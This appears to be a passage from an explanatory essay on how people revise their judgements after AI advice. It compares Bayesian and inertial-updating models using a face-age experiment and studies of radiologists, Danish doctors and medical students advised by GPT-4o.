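Kovach and colleagues studied advice closer in form to the doctor's, because their AI named an answer without giving a probability. They showed each of 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw the AI's judgement of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could then revise their estimate. The AI was right 76% of the time overall, 83% for people over 21 and 70% for people under 21.

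This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs, and the two beliefs were identical in 79% of them. Participants were on the right side of 50% in 62% of cases before the advice and 66% after it, and they would have done much better by copying the AI.

When participants did change their estimates, it was mostly because the AI contradicted something they were sure of. The table shows three cases in which the AI answered "over 21". The Bayes' rule results are calculated as if the AI's errors were independent of the participant's. The last three columns give the predictions of three fitted models.

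| Belief before | Bayes' rule | Participants' average | Grether-type model | Contraction rule | Inertial updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 0.45 | 0.69 | about 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | almost unchanged | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

By this standard, participants overreacted when they had been nearly certain of the opposite answer and underreacted when they had been unsure. The overreaction may have been sensible, because someone who answers 2.5% is claiming to be wrong only one time in 40, and few people can judge age from a photograph that well. Kovach and colleagues found that revising was most valuable in these cases.

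### Rival models of how people use a bare recommendation

The Grether-type model in the table has a b of 0.51, a d of 0.78 and a small bias towards "over 21". It fits the first row poorly because it multiplies odds, and very small odds multiplied by a moderate number are still small.

The contraction rule, which Shaowei Ke, Brian Wu and Chen Zhao proposed in 2024, ignores likelihood ratios. A person moves a fixed share of the way to a target:

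new belief = w × old belief + (1 − w) × target

After "over 21", the estimated w is 0.70 and the target is 0.85. Someone who starts at 0.025 therefore moves a long way towards 0.85, but someone who starts at 0.95 moves down towards it, which is the wrong direction.

Inertial updating avoids this by replacing the target with a threshold. People whose estimate is already past the threshold keep it, and everyone else moves part of the way to the threshold. In the table's version, the threshold for "over 21" is 0.68 and w is 0.59. This model captured 95% of the predictable variation in people's answers, compared with 91% for the contraction rule and 42% for the Grether-type model. A simpler version, with the threshold fixed at 0.50 and only w estimated, still captured 91%.

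Two of the three researchers helped devise inertial updating, but the contraction rule, which they didn't devise, also clearly beat the Grether-type model. Although inertial updating did better on average, the Grether-type model described 38% of participants better in a direct comparison of the two.

*Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2025) sets out the theory, in which a person treats advice as a constraint on what to believe and adopts the closest belief that satisfies it. Suppose our doctor takes a recommendation of B to mean that B is at least as likely as any other diagnosis. Under one common measure of closeness, she would move A and B to 0.425 each and leave C at 0.10 and D at 0.05, whereas Bayes' rule would cut C and D to about a quarter of those values. If the advisor recommended D instead, she would move A and D to 0.325 each. Neither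 of her calculations uses the advisor's accuracy. Nobody has tested these predictions with four diagnoses.

### Does it help to state the accuracy?

About half of the participants who judged faces received the AI's accuracy figures, including how often it recognised each age group. They updated their judgements in almost the same way as participants who didn't receive the figures, and the two groups ended up equally accurate.

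One reason may be that people learned little from the accuracy figures that they hadn't already guessed. At the end, participants who were given the figures estimated the AI's accuracy at 68% on average, and those who weren't estimated it at 67%. The true accuracy was 76%. Stating the accuracy could matter more when people badly misjudge it. The Danish doctors responded more strongly to positive results when the stated accuracy was higher, so they did not ignore the numbers altogether.

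### How the findings fit together

In all three experiments, people gave the AI too little weight on average, and many often didn't change their judgments at all. Both groups of medical professionals also failed to account for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. The face experiment can't show whether its participants did the same, because its main models assume that they ignored any overlap.

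The experiments disagree about how a person's initial estimate affects how much they change it. Grether's model matched the radiologists' average answers fairly well but did not capture the large changes made by people who were nearly certain about a face. The form of the advice could explain this difference, since the radiologists saw probabilities. But when Kovach and colleagues reanalysed the radiologists' answers, they found signs of the same pattern where the AI was confident, so the results may differ only in degree.

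None of the three studies closely matches the situation of a doctor who hears "B". The radiologists' b of 0.26 measures how they used a reported probability for one abnormality at a time. The Danish doctors saw a bare result with known error rates, but for only one disease, and those rates were deliberately unequal. The participants judging faces heard the name of an answer, but there were only two possible answers, so they didn't have to consider how the advisor's errors were spread among wrong answers or how to divide the remaining probability.

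*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 257 Chinese medical students. In each of 15 cases, the students divided 100 points among five possible treatments, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. For half the students, the advice named one treatment; for the rest, it named two and gave a probability for each. Exactly one treatment was correct, and students earned more for accurate probabilities, according to the experiment's registration, *Belief Updating under AI Advice* (Khanna, 2025).

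GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time. If its errors were spread evenly over the other four of the five options, its recommendation would have a likelihood ratio of 11, almost the same as our doctor's 12. But the researchers used GPT-4o's own answers, and its mistakes probably fell on the more plausible treatments.

These students erred in the opposite direction from the radiologists. When the advice came with an explanation, they updated as if GPT-4o were 88% accurate in the cases it got right and 79% accurate in the cases it got wrong. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong, because GPT-4o's reasoning was equally persuasive in both cases. The students may also have had more reason than the radiologists to defer, since they got only 62% of similar questions right on their own.
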